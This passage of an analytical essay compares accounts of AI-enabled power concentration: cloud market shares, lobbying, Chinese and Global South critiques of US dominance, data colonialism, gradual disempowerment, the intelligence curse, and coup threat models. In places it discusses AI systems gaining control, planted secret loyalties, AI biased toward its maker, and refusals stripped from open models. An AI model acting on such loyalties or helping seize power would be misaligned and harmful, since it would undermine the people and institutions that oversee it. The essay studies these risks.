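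Money and size then give these companies political influence. Brennan and colleagues' most concrete evidence comes from US states competing to attract data centres. In 2019 Indiana exempted data centres from sales tax on equipment and energy for up to 50 years, while residents pay 7% on their electricity. A 1,000-megawatt data centre there would spend about $493 million a year on power, so the exemption could cost the state more than $1.7 billion over 50 years. In Georgia, electricity bills rose by 37% in less than two years, partly to pay for extra power for data centres.

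The best-known national dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to document and review them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress that regulation was "essential", but about fifteen months later OpenAI lobbied against the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

The companies' influence in turn protects their control of computing. Tax breaks, cheap electricity and light regulation make it easier for them to build data centres on a scale that few rivals can afford. The largest technology companies spent over $180 billion on data centres in 2024, and four of them planned to spend $300 billion in 2025.

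The early steps of this loop rest on better evidence than the later ones. A contract can show that OpenAI depended on Microsoft, but showing that lobbying caused a veto is much harder. A governor who cared about his state's biggest industry might have vetoed the bill even without the lobbying. *Artificial Power* also collects cases in which companies got what they wanted, so it is weak evidence of how often they do.

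Dependence can run in both directions, too. OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would deny Microsoft its most advanced technology.

Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* adds that controlling a basic technology can give a company the power to set rules. Dominant companies in earlier industrial eras were rich, but governments largely kept control of competition policy and labour standards. Anthropic's decision about who could use Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of a company setting the rules.

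### Three years of cloud figures

If the loop works, the three biggest cloud companies should at least be keeping their market share. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives their share up to 2025, and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's figures for 2026.

| Third quarter of | World spending on cloud infrastructure | Share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Their approximate revenue from it |
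|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $68 billion | 61% | $41 billion |
| 2024 | about $84 billion | 62% | $52 billion |
| 2025 | $107 billion | 63% | $67 billion |
| 2026 | $168 billion | 61% | $102 billion |

The last column multiplies spending by share, and the 2024 spending figure comes from Synergy's remark that the market doubled in the two years to 2026. The three companies' revenue from this market grew about two and a half times, but their combined share held steady. They also compete with one another. In the year to autumn 2026, Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% while Google's rose from 13% to 16%.

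Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. For the companies Haranas lists, the total is about 1,360, below the threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Concentration is probably higher in the specialised computing that frontier AI needs, where Stead and Hobbs put the same three companies' share at over two-thirds.

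New competitors have also entered the market. Anthropic, with a 2% share, and SpaceX, with 3%, joined Synergy's top ten for the first time that autumn. SpaceX had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Brennan and colleagues had already noted that it was deep in debt and got nearly all its business from large technology companies such as Microsoft. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

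The figures also count against the claim in *Artificial Power* that AI was a bubble with little market demand. Anthropic's 2% alone comes to more than $3 billion in three months. There could still be a bubble, because revenue isn't profit and some of the spending on cloud services is investors' money passing from one AI company to another. But lack of demand is no longer a good reason to expect it to burst.

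### Competition, open models and governments

Model makers face stiffer competition than cloud companies do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It performed about as well as the leading American models and needed far less computing to train. Contrary to Hao's prediction, a company or government that can run a good model on its own machines would not have to rely on OpenAI and a handful of competitors for advanced AI, although it may have to accept a model that is several months behind.

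Brennan and her co-authors reply that the cloud companies win either way, because they control the supply if computing stays scarce, and people use more of it if better methods make it cheap, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. An argument that leads to the same conclusion whatever happens deserves some suspicion, but so far the figures fit it. In the year and a half after R1 appeared, the three companies' share hardly changed and their revenue kept climbing.

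Open models may restrain the heads of AI companies more than the owners of data centres. If open models caught up with the companies' own, company heads would lose their exclusive access, but people would still need data centres to run the models.

The Living Library's *Harms of AI*, a summary of one of Acemoglu's papers, concludes that promoting competition may not be enough to address the harms that worry him, and that governments may also have to regulate AI and redirect research. Competing companies that all make money from surveillance would still produce a lot of it.

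Governments sometimes overrule even the largest companies, and Brennan and colleagues give several examples. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had to give up its plan to buy the chip designer Arm. American export controls closed off a large market to Nvidia, over its objections. The US Justice Department won its monopoly case against Google and asked the court to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but the judge refused in September 2025. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more recent case.

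In these examples, the companies tend to get their way on taxes, electricity and safety rules, but to lose when officials think national security is at stake. They seem to have great influence over the state but not control of it.

Brennan and her co-authors would answer that the antitrust cases do not address the AI industry's power, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as its "chief enabler". They also point out that people from the industry, such as investor David Sacks, took senior posts under Trump. These points are good reasons to doubt that the government will restrain the companies, though it still has the power to.

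### Who decides what AI is for

Acemoglu and Johnson care more about who chooses the direction of technology than about market share. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), written with the economist David Autor, they argue that a few dominant companies spread their business models through the whole industry. Start-ups build products that those companies will buy or that make the start-ups attractive to acquire. Since the leading AI companies are good at selling automation, the industry produces a lot of automation and few tools that make workers' skills more valuable. Researchers have also moved into industry, which hired 21% of new American AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70% by 2020.

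Automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital. The three economists note that labour's share of US national income fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016, and in manufacturing it fell from 74% to 46%. Capital is distributed much less equally than pay, so this shift concentrates wealth, which they think endangers democracy. A company may even choose automation that makes it less productive if weakening workers' bargaining position leaves more for managers and shareholders.

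This is a slower version of human redundancy, and it doesn't require superintelligence. All three economists think artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could outdo people at every kind of thinking, is a distant goal. They wrote in February 2026 that AI wasn't ready to automate most expert work. That looks too cautious for programming, where AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. If they have underestimated AI, their argument implies that its owners will gain power faster than the economists expect.

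Critics have attacked several parts of this argument. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen said that labour's share has fallen only from 62% to 60% once you count pay in company shares, which he called hardly a tragedy. Acemoglu replied that he worries about automation without enough new kinds of work for people to move into. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objects that millions of separate business decisions determine how a technology affects jobs. If that is right, both governments and Microsoft will find AI hard to steer.

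Acemoglu and Johnson also claim that people rarely question technology leaders about the future they are building. Noah Smith's negative *Book review* of *Power and Progress* gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that fear of AI taking jobs is so common that it comes up at almost every technology event he attends in San Francisco. In *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), Henry Farrell defends a narrower version of the claim. He takes "persuasion" in the book to mean social influence and control of the agenda, which make it hard for ideas that well-connected people dislike to spread. Smith's objection is weaker against this version, because people at those events can talk about job losses without changing what anyone there builds.

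### Ownership and existing influence as risk factors

These authors give most of the weight to what companies already own and whom they influence. Regime type matters much less to them than to Amodei or Aschenbrenner. Acemoglu and Johnson write that AI gives both elected and authoritarian governments tools of repression, and *Artificial Power* finds the same support for the industry under two very different presidents.

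Hao and Acemoglu also give little weight to individual character. Hao describes Altman as an exceptionally persuasive storyteller, but uses him mainly to explain how OpenAI became so powerful. Angelo (2026) writes in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’* that Acemoglu regards even Donald Trump as a symptom of an older problem.

Part of the disagreement with AI safety researchers is moral. Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler that freedom requires "nondomination", which includes protection from people who have much more power than you do. By that standard, a company that could cut off a hospital's computing already has too much power, even if it never would. Someone who counts only attempts to seize power would leave that company out of a ranking unless it made one.

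### Whether fear of a takeover distracts from present power

Brennan and her co-authors think that people who warn of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the AI industry, because an AI that might end humanity sounds like a good investment and like something the United States can't let China build first. They also think these warnings drew attention away from the harm that faulty and discriminatory systems were already doing. In their account, governments responded with mostly voluntary safety measures and designed some of them with companies such as Anthropic. Hao also distrusts the industry's promises, and calls AGI "largely rhetorical", an excuse for OpenAI to pursue more wealth and power.

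This criticism fits Anthropic's paper about 2028 well, because the paper used the threat from China to argue for policies that would help American AI companies.

The idea that fear of catastrophe only helps AI companies fits the case of SB 1047 badly. The bill's sponsors included the political arms of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on economic inequality. Two people from the Economic Security Project contributed to *Artificial Power* or commented on it. People who feared catastrophe and people who feared corporate power both supported the bill. Much of the industry fought it, which companies would have had little reason to do if the fear behind the bill only helped them.

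The charge of flattery is also not evidence about what AI can do, because a company gains by telling investors that its product is powerful whether or not this is true. AI systems can be both flawed and dangerous, as Claude Mythos Preview was in 2026. Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existential risk arguments make AI look all-powerful when it is really flawed, and the argument about ownership would be stronger if it allowed for both flaws and danger.

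### Whether present influence differs from seizing a state

Safety researchers can reply that influencing a state is different in kind from taking it over. A company that wins a tax break from Indiana still has to obey Indiana's courts, and voters can replace the legislators who granted the break. The defeat of SB 1047 was also only partial, because the same governor signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject, in 2025. The critics have good evidence that companies are acquiring power, but no evidence of the entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs require for extreme power concentration.

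The distinction becomes less clear as governments depend more on AI. In the 80,000 Hours story, Apex AI gains control without a coup, through a process very close to the loop in *Artificial Power* but with more capable AI. Anyone who finds that story plausible has reason to take today's cloud contracts and lobbying seriously as its possible early stages.

Who owns the computers also affects which company heads are most dangerous. A leader whose company rents computing has suppliers who could cut it off if they noticed something suspicious. Google and SpaceX have both frontier models and their own data centres, so their leaders are much less exposed to this check. The check may be weak, since a supplier might not know what its customer is doing, but it is a reason to rank the heads of those two companies as more dangerous than leaders who have to rent.

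Hao's main historical precedent is the East India Company, which Amodei also cites. She told Hendrix that the company began with trade, gained economic and then political leverage in India, and eventually ruled it with the backing of the British crown. This is good evidence that commercial dependence can end in conquest. But the company never ruled Britain, and the British government took control of India from it in 1858. The precedent therefore gives people in other countries more reason to fear American companies allied with the US government than it gives Americans to fear that a company will overthrow their government.

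## Chinese and Global South analyses that name the United States

People in other countries can fear what American companies and the US government might do together, even if those companies never threaten Washington. Chinese officials and several Chinese scholars rank the United States first largely for this reason. Writers on "data colonialism", who often study Africa and Latin America, mostly rank American companies first. A newer argument about countries that import their AI applies to both American and Chinese suppliers.

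### Official Chinese statements

Chinese officials imply a ranking by accusing the United States far more than any other country, though they don't publish ordered lists of threats. The Foreign Ministry made its fullest accusation in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), which China Daily reprinted. Its section on technology is mostly about who can deny technology to whom. The ministry says that the United States forced a semiconductor agreement on Japan in the 1980s, and that Japanese chipmakers' market share then fell from 50% to 10%. It sees the same method in the campaign against Huawei, which lost its supply of American chips and operating systems, and in the sanctions on more than 1,000 other Chinese companies. The Japanese example is weaker than it looks, because the decline took decades and South Korean competition contributed heavily to it.

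In 2026 Chinese officials made similar charges about AI. A spokesperson said in the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* that Washington asks big technology companies to directly serve its political and military aims. After reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to American companies' AI, a Defence Ministry spokesperson condemned using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

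China's Commerce Ministry called American threats of sanctions over distillation "a typical form of AI hegemony" and said that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). US officials reply that they object only to extraction on a scale that amounts to theft, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. By September the ministry was accusing Washington of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*.

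Beijing uses milder language when it addresses the whole world. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) names no country and calls on everyone to "reduce and remove technology barriers". President Xi Jinping didn't criticise the United States by name in his keynote speech at the 2026 World AI Conference. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and most listeners probably understood him to mean the United States. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and announced that a World AI Cooperation Organization now existed in Shanghai.

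The implied ranking puts the US government first, with American companies as its instruments. As a risk factor, officials stress control of things other countries need, above all chips, because whoever controls them can withhold them.

### Chinese scholars on American companies and the American state

Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University, gives the most systematic scholarly critique of American digital hegemony. She published it in Qiushi, the CCP's main journal, so it is also close to an official position. Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* translates it in full.

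Cai describes a loop in which American companies' better technology attracts users worldwide to their platforms, and the platforms then collect data that improves the technology. The US government protects this loop through trade rules and technical standards. *Artificial Power* describes a similar loop inside the United States, but Cai also covers foreign policy. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, has carried front-line communications in wars, and Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. American law can also require companies to hand over data they store abroad.

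Her translator objects that she hardly distinguishes the interests of American companies from those of the American state, although Anthropic and Nvidia have both clashed with Washington. That is a fair criticism of her account of motives, but it gives foreign governments little reassurance. If American companies tend to lose when officials think national security is at stake, other countries should expect Washington to get its way over the technology in the disputes that matter most.

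A 2025 editorial in Beijing Cultural Review, a magazine that publishes many liberal intellectuals, argues that the influence runs the other way. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* summarises its claim that right-wing investors such as Peter Thiel exaggerate the rivalry with China to get export controls abroad and deregulation at home. This puts company owners first and the government second. Jeffrey Ding, who edits ChinAI, finds some of the editorial's comparisons "overly crude". The history of chip controls also only partly fits the editorial, since Anthropic campaigned for them but Nvidia, which had far more to lose, opposed them.

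Da Wei, who directs a security centre at Tsinghua University, argues that the United States is dismantling its own hegemony and that China has neither the will nor the capacity to replace it, as Yang reports in *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?* He may be right about alliances, but American companies still have most of the world's AI compute.

### Chinese writers who worry about power at home

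In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, attacked a plan to screen passengers on the Beijing subway with facial recognition. Her essay, *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology*, describes a woman who worked in the media and told Lao that she trusted the police with her data but not companies. Lao said she felt the opposite, because a company that misused her data could cost her some money, while public authorities could take away her "reputation, occupation, freedom, health, or life".

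She also thought that in China any data a company holds is in effect available to the government, and that the government consists of particular people with "their own selfish desires". This is a ranking by severity, and the deciding factor is coercive power, which Amodei also had in mind when he put states above companies.

In *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, literature professor Tao Dongfeng imagines a ruler who implants a tiny chip in people's brains and no longer needs propaganda or threats to make them loyal. Most of his examples are foreign, including Nazi Germany, which may be how he got the essay published. *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, a study of the Chinese legal order, considers the risk from companies, warning of "large model behemoths" and an "Algorithmic Leviathan" that countries and their laws must confront.

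Essays like these are scarce, but their scarcity is poor evidence of what Chinese scholars believe. Censors deleted a later post in which Lao criticised surveillance during the pandemic, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*. Scholars who think the United States is the greatest threat can publish in Qiushi, while those who think it is the CCP have good reason to keep quiet. The balance of published Chinese opinion is therefore very weak evidence for ranking the United States first, and the arguments for that ranking have to be judged on their merits.

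### Whether export controls and market share amount to misuse

American chip controls help the United States acquire power, which is the first part of Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration. The US government uses the controls to keep a rival behind, and supporters such as Anthropic say they want a lead of a year or two.

The controls haven't yet produced the disempowerment and entrenchment that the definition also requires. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier, and the Commerce Ministry itself cites nearly 200 American start-ups that want to keep using Chinese models. Congress, the courts or the next president could also change the rules. Beijing's best reply is that none of them answer to anyone outside the United States. Under the November 2026 rule, a buyer in Indonesia or Brazil can't get most advanced AI chips without American permission.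 That is already a loss of freedom by Acemoglu's standard of "nondomination", though it is not a seizure of power.

Market share is even weaker evidence, because a company can win customers by selling a better product. It becomes a source of coercive power when customers can't leave and the supplier or its government can cut them off. In the clearest case, Washington used other companies' products as leverage against Huawei, whose phone business suffered quickly. But the pressure also gave Huawei a reason to make its own chips.

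The official Chinese case therefore shows that the United States has the means to dominate others through AI and is willing to use technology as leverage. It offers much less evidence about whether American leaders want to rule anyone. The Defence Ministry's complaint about military dominance is more relevant to that question because it concerns force.

### How official Chinese texts treat China's own conduct

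TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, lists many dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), including terrorists who want weapons, foreign "cognitive warfare", and AI that tries to seize control from humans. It also lists the export restrictions of "certain countries" as a threat to the supply of chips. The framework has no explicit entry for a government that uses AI against its own citizens.

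It comes close once, when it warns that AI could profile people by their behaviour and social status and then treat some groups worse than others. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes Chinese patents for systems that would do much the same. One would class residents as high risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had no steady job for over a year, or reportedly stayed at home for a week. Patents show what a company or police bureau would like to build, but the authorities may never deploy all of these systems.

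A second version of the framework followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it and think control of political content will remain Beijing's priority. The new version adds that AI reduces "the value of labor as a production factor". This is the human redundancy that Stead and Hobbs fear, but the Chinese drafters treat it as a problem of jobs and social stability. The framework also calls for humans to keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer think that in practice this means the Communist Party.

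The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* supports privacy in general terms and calls for public bodies to be "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI, but doesn't mention police or surveillance. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, notes that the plan also doesn't mention freedom of expression or access to information. She also cites *The party's AI* (2025), in which the Australian think tank ASPI finds that China uses language models to monitor ethnic minorities at home and abroad.

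Beijing is also inconsistent about technology barriers. In the same framework, it treats foreign export restrictions as a safety risk but tells Chinese developers to obey export controls when they supply models abroad. According to Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* forum, media had reported by July 2026 that China might restrict access to some of its open models.

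Chinese diplomats would reply that how a state governs its own people is a matter of sovereignty, and that the real danger is one country imposing its will on others. The Current Affairs critic makes the same point, and both arguments leave out the people who live in China. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026), an activist article, starts with those people. It describes how the authorities used surveillance tools like those in Xinjiang to enforce pandemic rules across the country, and notes that China has exported such tools to other authoritarian states.

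The charges against the United States may still be true, but the official texts never compare it with the CCP, so they can't show that it should rank higher.

### Data colonialism

Academics who write about data colonialism have no such reason to protect Beijing. The sociologist Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) uses South Africa to make the case against the United States. He argues that colonial powers once controlled a country by owning its railways and ports, and that American companies now do so by owning its software, hardware and network connections.

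Foreign companies extract rent from South Africans, for instance through the commission Uber takes on each ride, and they also extract data that they use to improve their products. Local rivals have less money and less data, so they fall further behind. Kwet adds that American intelligence agencies can access much of the data the companies collect. He puts the companies and the US government together at the top and stresses one factor, ownership of the infrastructure.

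Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), define data colonialism more broadly, as the appropriation of human life as a raw material for profit. They think people in rich countries are subject to it too, and that it has two centres of power, the United States and China. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane takes a view closer to Kwet's. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), she argues that corporations have replaced governments as the drivers of colonialism, and that they often act in the name of helping the poor. One of her examples is Facebook's self-assigned project to map where people live across Africa.

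The comparison with colonialism explains how money and data leave a country, but exaggerates how helpless the country is. Colonial armies forced people to comply, but in 2016 India's telecoms regulator was able to block Facebook's plan to offer a free but limited version of the internet. A small country with few engineers would find it harder to refuse a foreign product, especially once its schools and ministries run on it. Dependence is therefore a more useful risk factor than extraction for ranking who might misuse AI, since a supplier can have power over its customer even if it makes only a fair profit or none.

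### Dependence on foreign models in Uganda

This dependence can arise without anyone planning it, as in Uganda. Training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most local developers, so the makers of a chatbot for Ugandan languages adapted Qwen-3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang reports that the chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and also softens criticism of Uganda's government. The developers may not have intended either effect. Chinese rules require companies to keep politically sensitive material out of their models, and those controls can remain after someone abroad retrains the model for another purpose.

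Alibaba can't switch this chatbot off, because the developers have their own copy. An open model therefore protects a country from the kind of cut-off that hurt Huawei, but it may have a slant that the country can't easily detect. An American model that Ugandans rent over the internet may criticise their president freely, but its owner or the US government could withdraw it.

Many governments in the Global South want to avoid choosing between American and Chinese AI. In 2025 the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, declared that digital sovereignty and the right to development were the key to governing AI. China's Foreign Ministry used similar language in August 2026 when it objected to American demands that countries pick one AI ecosystem, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)*. Yet India and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, an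 American-led agreement on AI supply chains, and seem to fear dependence on China at least as much as dependence on the United States. Fortune describes the new Shanghai organisation as possibly China's answer to Pax Silica.

Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, wrote in the DigiChina forum that cheap open models give Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". According to Wang, Chinese models accounted for more than half of the world's AI use in February 2026, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process). If dependence is the main risk factor, the United States ranks first in chips and cloud computing, but its lead in the models that poor countries use is far from secure.

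### Whether AI-enabled coups will come first in developing countries

Some people who worry about AI-enabled coups argued in 2026 that the first ones will happen in countries that use frontier AI but don't produce it. They reason that a supplier's safeguards reflect the laws and politics of its own country. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over mass surveillance, for example, the limit it insisted on protected Americans. An American company could help a foreign politician take power without breaking American law, and a Chinese company could do the same under Chinese law.

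The help might come from a government that wants minerals, a military base or a friendly vote at the United Nations, or from a company that wants a market. Plotters would test surveillance and political strategy where the courts and the press are weak, and could later use the same methods in richer countries.

Foreign help has precedents. In 1954 the CIA organised a coup against Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken land from the American company United Fruit. Historians still disagree about whether the company's interests or fear of communism mattered more to Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. The alleged beneficiaries in Uganda and Zambia were already in power, so these cases support fears of entrenchment more than of coups.

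The claim about safeguards is only partly right. Companies generally train one model for customers everywhere, and a model that refuses to plan a coup in Washington will probably refuse to plan one in Kampala. The protection fails if the company makes a special version for a favoured government, or if the plotters strip the refusals out of an open model, in which case they wouldn't need a foreign sponsor.

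A better objection is cost. Robot armies make least sense where soldiers' wages are low, so coups that depend on replacing soldiers should become practical later in poor countries. Surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice are much cheaper, and a ruler can use them alongside his existing soldiers. That would favour presidents over outsiders, as in Forethought's threat models.

The prediction that AI-assisted takeovers will happen first in developing countries is also likely to come true even if AI makes little difference, because most coups since 1950 have happened there. A president using a chatbot to plan a coup would be weak evidence that AI mattered. A plot that needed AI to succeed would be better evidence, for example if AI surveillance had exposed the officers who would otherwise have stopped it.

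If the argument is right, the person most likely to seize power with AI is a local ruler or general whom the United States or China supplies, not the leader of either country. One such coup might matter little outside the country where it happens, but a supplier that gained lasting control of enough countries this way could hold much of the world's territory and votes without a coup at home.

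## Accounts that blame structures and rank no one

Every author discussed so far blames someone for AI-enabled power concentration, whether a ruling party, a president, a company head or a foreign supplier. Two works from early 2025 argue that most people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. If these works are right, asking which actor is most dangerous could distract from the cause.

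### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, states and cultures give people even roughly what they want. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the paper puts more weight on the fact that these systems have never been able to run without people, so neglecting people has always harmed the systems too.

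AI could end this dependence through many separate decisions that each make sense to the person making them. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, but most consumers get their money by working. As wages disappear, businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, and AI officials might be cheaper, quicker and less corrupt than human ones.

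The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because rulers needed people's labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues reverse this argument, reasoning that states could become less responsive if rulers no longer needed these contributions. This leads to what Stead and Hobbs call human redundancy. Citizens might still vote, but the politicians they elected would rely on AI to propose and draft laws and to interpret existing ones.

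Culture would change too. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. An ideology that spread mainly through AI systems could do far more harm before anything stopped it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state just as it stopped needing them. The money would keep them fed, but they would have little to bargain with if a later government cut it.

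Nobody in this account needs to want power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents together. It could end with no person in charge, because AI systems might come to make most of the decisions. That outcome wouldn't meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, which requires one actor or a small group to hold the power.

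### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reason in much the same way, but expect some people to end up ahead, at least for a while. Their argument starts inside large companies, where managers first stop hiring junior staff because AI does the work more cheaply, then dismiss the ones they have. The same thing then happens to middle managers. Eventually a few executives direct a huge AI workforce, and some boards may replace the executives as well.

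If AI replaces labour, money will buy more than it does now. Today, a billionaire who wants to hire a brilliant scientist has to find one, recognise the talent and persuade the scientist to take the job. With good enough AI, anyone who could afford the chips could run thousands of copies of a brilliant researcher. Talented people without money would lose the usual ways of rising, such as founding a company or making a discovery. Drago and Laine therefore expect whoever holds capital when AI replaces labour to have a permanent advantage.

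Drago and Laine also expect governments and companies to stop investing in people who no longer bring in taxes or profits. Parents may still want human teachers once AI does all the engineering, but a state that no longer taxes engineers has much less reason to pay for schools.

### The comparison with oil-rich states

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who gets his money from these resources doesn't need a productive population.

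The record is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each was under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 live births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to how much each ruler feared a revolt, which gave Oman's sultan good reason to buy his people's loyalty.

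Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known exception. It had honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it found oil, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This research is encouraging for the United States and Europe.

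Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Norway's government may treat its people well because it still needs them as taxpayers. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's public revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Hadshar expects almost all revenue to come from AI eventually, so governments might no longer need their people as taxpayers.

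Dependence on one source of money can't explain everything, though. Mining provides about a third of public revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, close to oil's share in Norway, yet the Congolese are among the poorest people in the world. Timor-Leste has held competitive elections since it became independent in 2002, although petroleum has long paid for most of its budget. Institutions clearly matter a lot, even in some countries where they are new.

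AI differs from oil in ways that mostly make the problem worse. Oil states still need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the ruler, and AI could eventually do all of this. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. The fear of revolt that helped the people of Oman would fade if the government had armed drones and near-total surveillance. One difference is more hopeful, because many countries found oil when they were poor and badly governed, whereas the country that leads in AI is a rich, long-established democracy.

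Drago and Laine suggest tracking corporate taxes as a share of government revenue to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5% across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If it approaches the share that oil provides in Norway or Saudi Arabia, governments will need their workers much less. At 11.5%, they still have good reason to keep those workers productive, so the theory is mainly a prediction about later decades or a period of very fast automation.

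### Hadshar's three dynamics

80,000 Hours used to describe the problem mainly in terms of the people who might seize power. Its earlier guide, *AI-enabled power grabs*, listed three pathways that roughly match Davidson's corporate, military and executive coups.

In the current 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar describes power grabs as only one of three dynamics. The others are economic forces, which could make some companies or countries rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and "epistemic interference", which damages people's ability to understand events and respond together. This interference can be deliberate, as when a company trains its AI to give advice that favours the company, or it can happen because technology changes too fast for people to follow.

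Hadshar worries most about risks that combine. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier, and whoever seizes a government or a leading company can then collect more wealth and control more information. Confused citizens are slower to stop any of this. She imagines an America that still holds elections, but where party officials choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour big technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the largest handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

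The evidence is thinnest for epistemic interference. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, cited research finding that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to fool than many fear. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly need AI to sort through information for them, and that judges and journalists matter more here than the average voter. She also accepted that AI could leave the public better informed.

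In the interview, Hadshar gave two reasons for moving away from coups, the subject of her first draft. She now cared more about the other dynamics, and she thought coups were too "spicy" a topic, likely to divide people along party lines. Because the second reason is tactical, the milder title is weak evidence that 80,000 Hours thinks presidents and company heads are less dangerous than it used to. Hadshar also said she worried more about powerful people deliberately pursuing power than about structures alone, and that we would probably end up in a world where people do this.

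But she also thinks a power grab may come at the end of a long and messy process, when the world already looks very different. The organisation that takes control might be some mixture of people and AI that doesn't exist yet, which any ranking of today's presidents, parties and companies would leave out.

### Safeguards that move the risk to someone else

Hadshar warns that some measures against power grabs may only make another actor more likely to succeed. Government oversight of AI companies makes a corporate coup harder, but officials could abuse the access it gives them. Aschenbrenner's government-led project would have an extreme form of this problem.

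Her other example is less convincing. Audits that detect secret loyalties would stop a company from planting them for a coup, but they would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly building in a way to disable its AI if a president misused it. A company could get much of the same protection openly, by publishing the orders its AI will refuse and writing them into its contracts. A president could reject those terms, but the public would know.

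An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for rankings. Suppose a company head has an 8% chance of seizing power and a president has a 6% chance, and only one of them can succeed. New oversight cuts the company head's chance to 4% but raises the president's to 11%. The ranking was correct and the oversight works as intended on the top-ranked actor, but the total chance that one of them seizes power rises from 14% to 15%.

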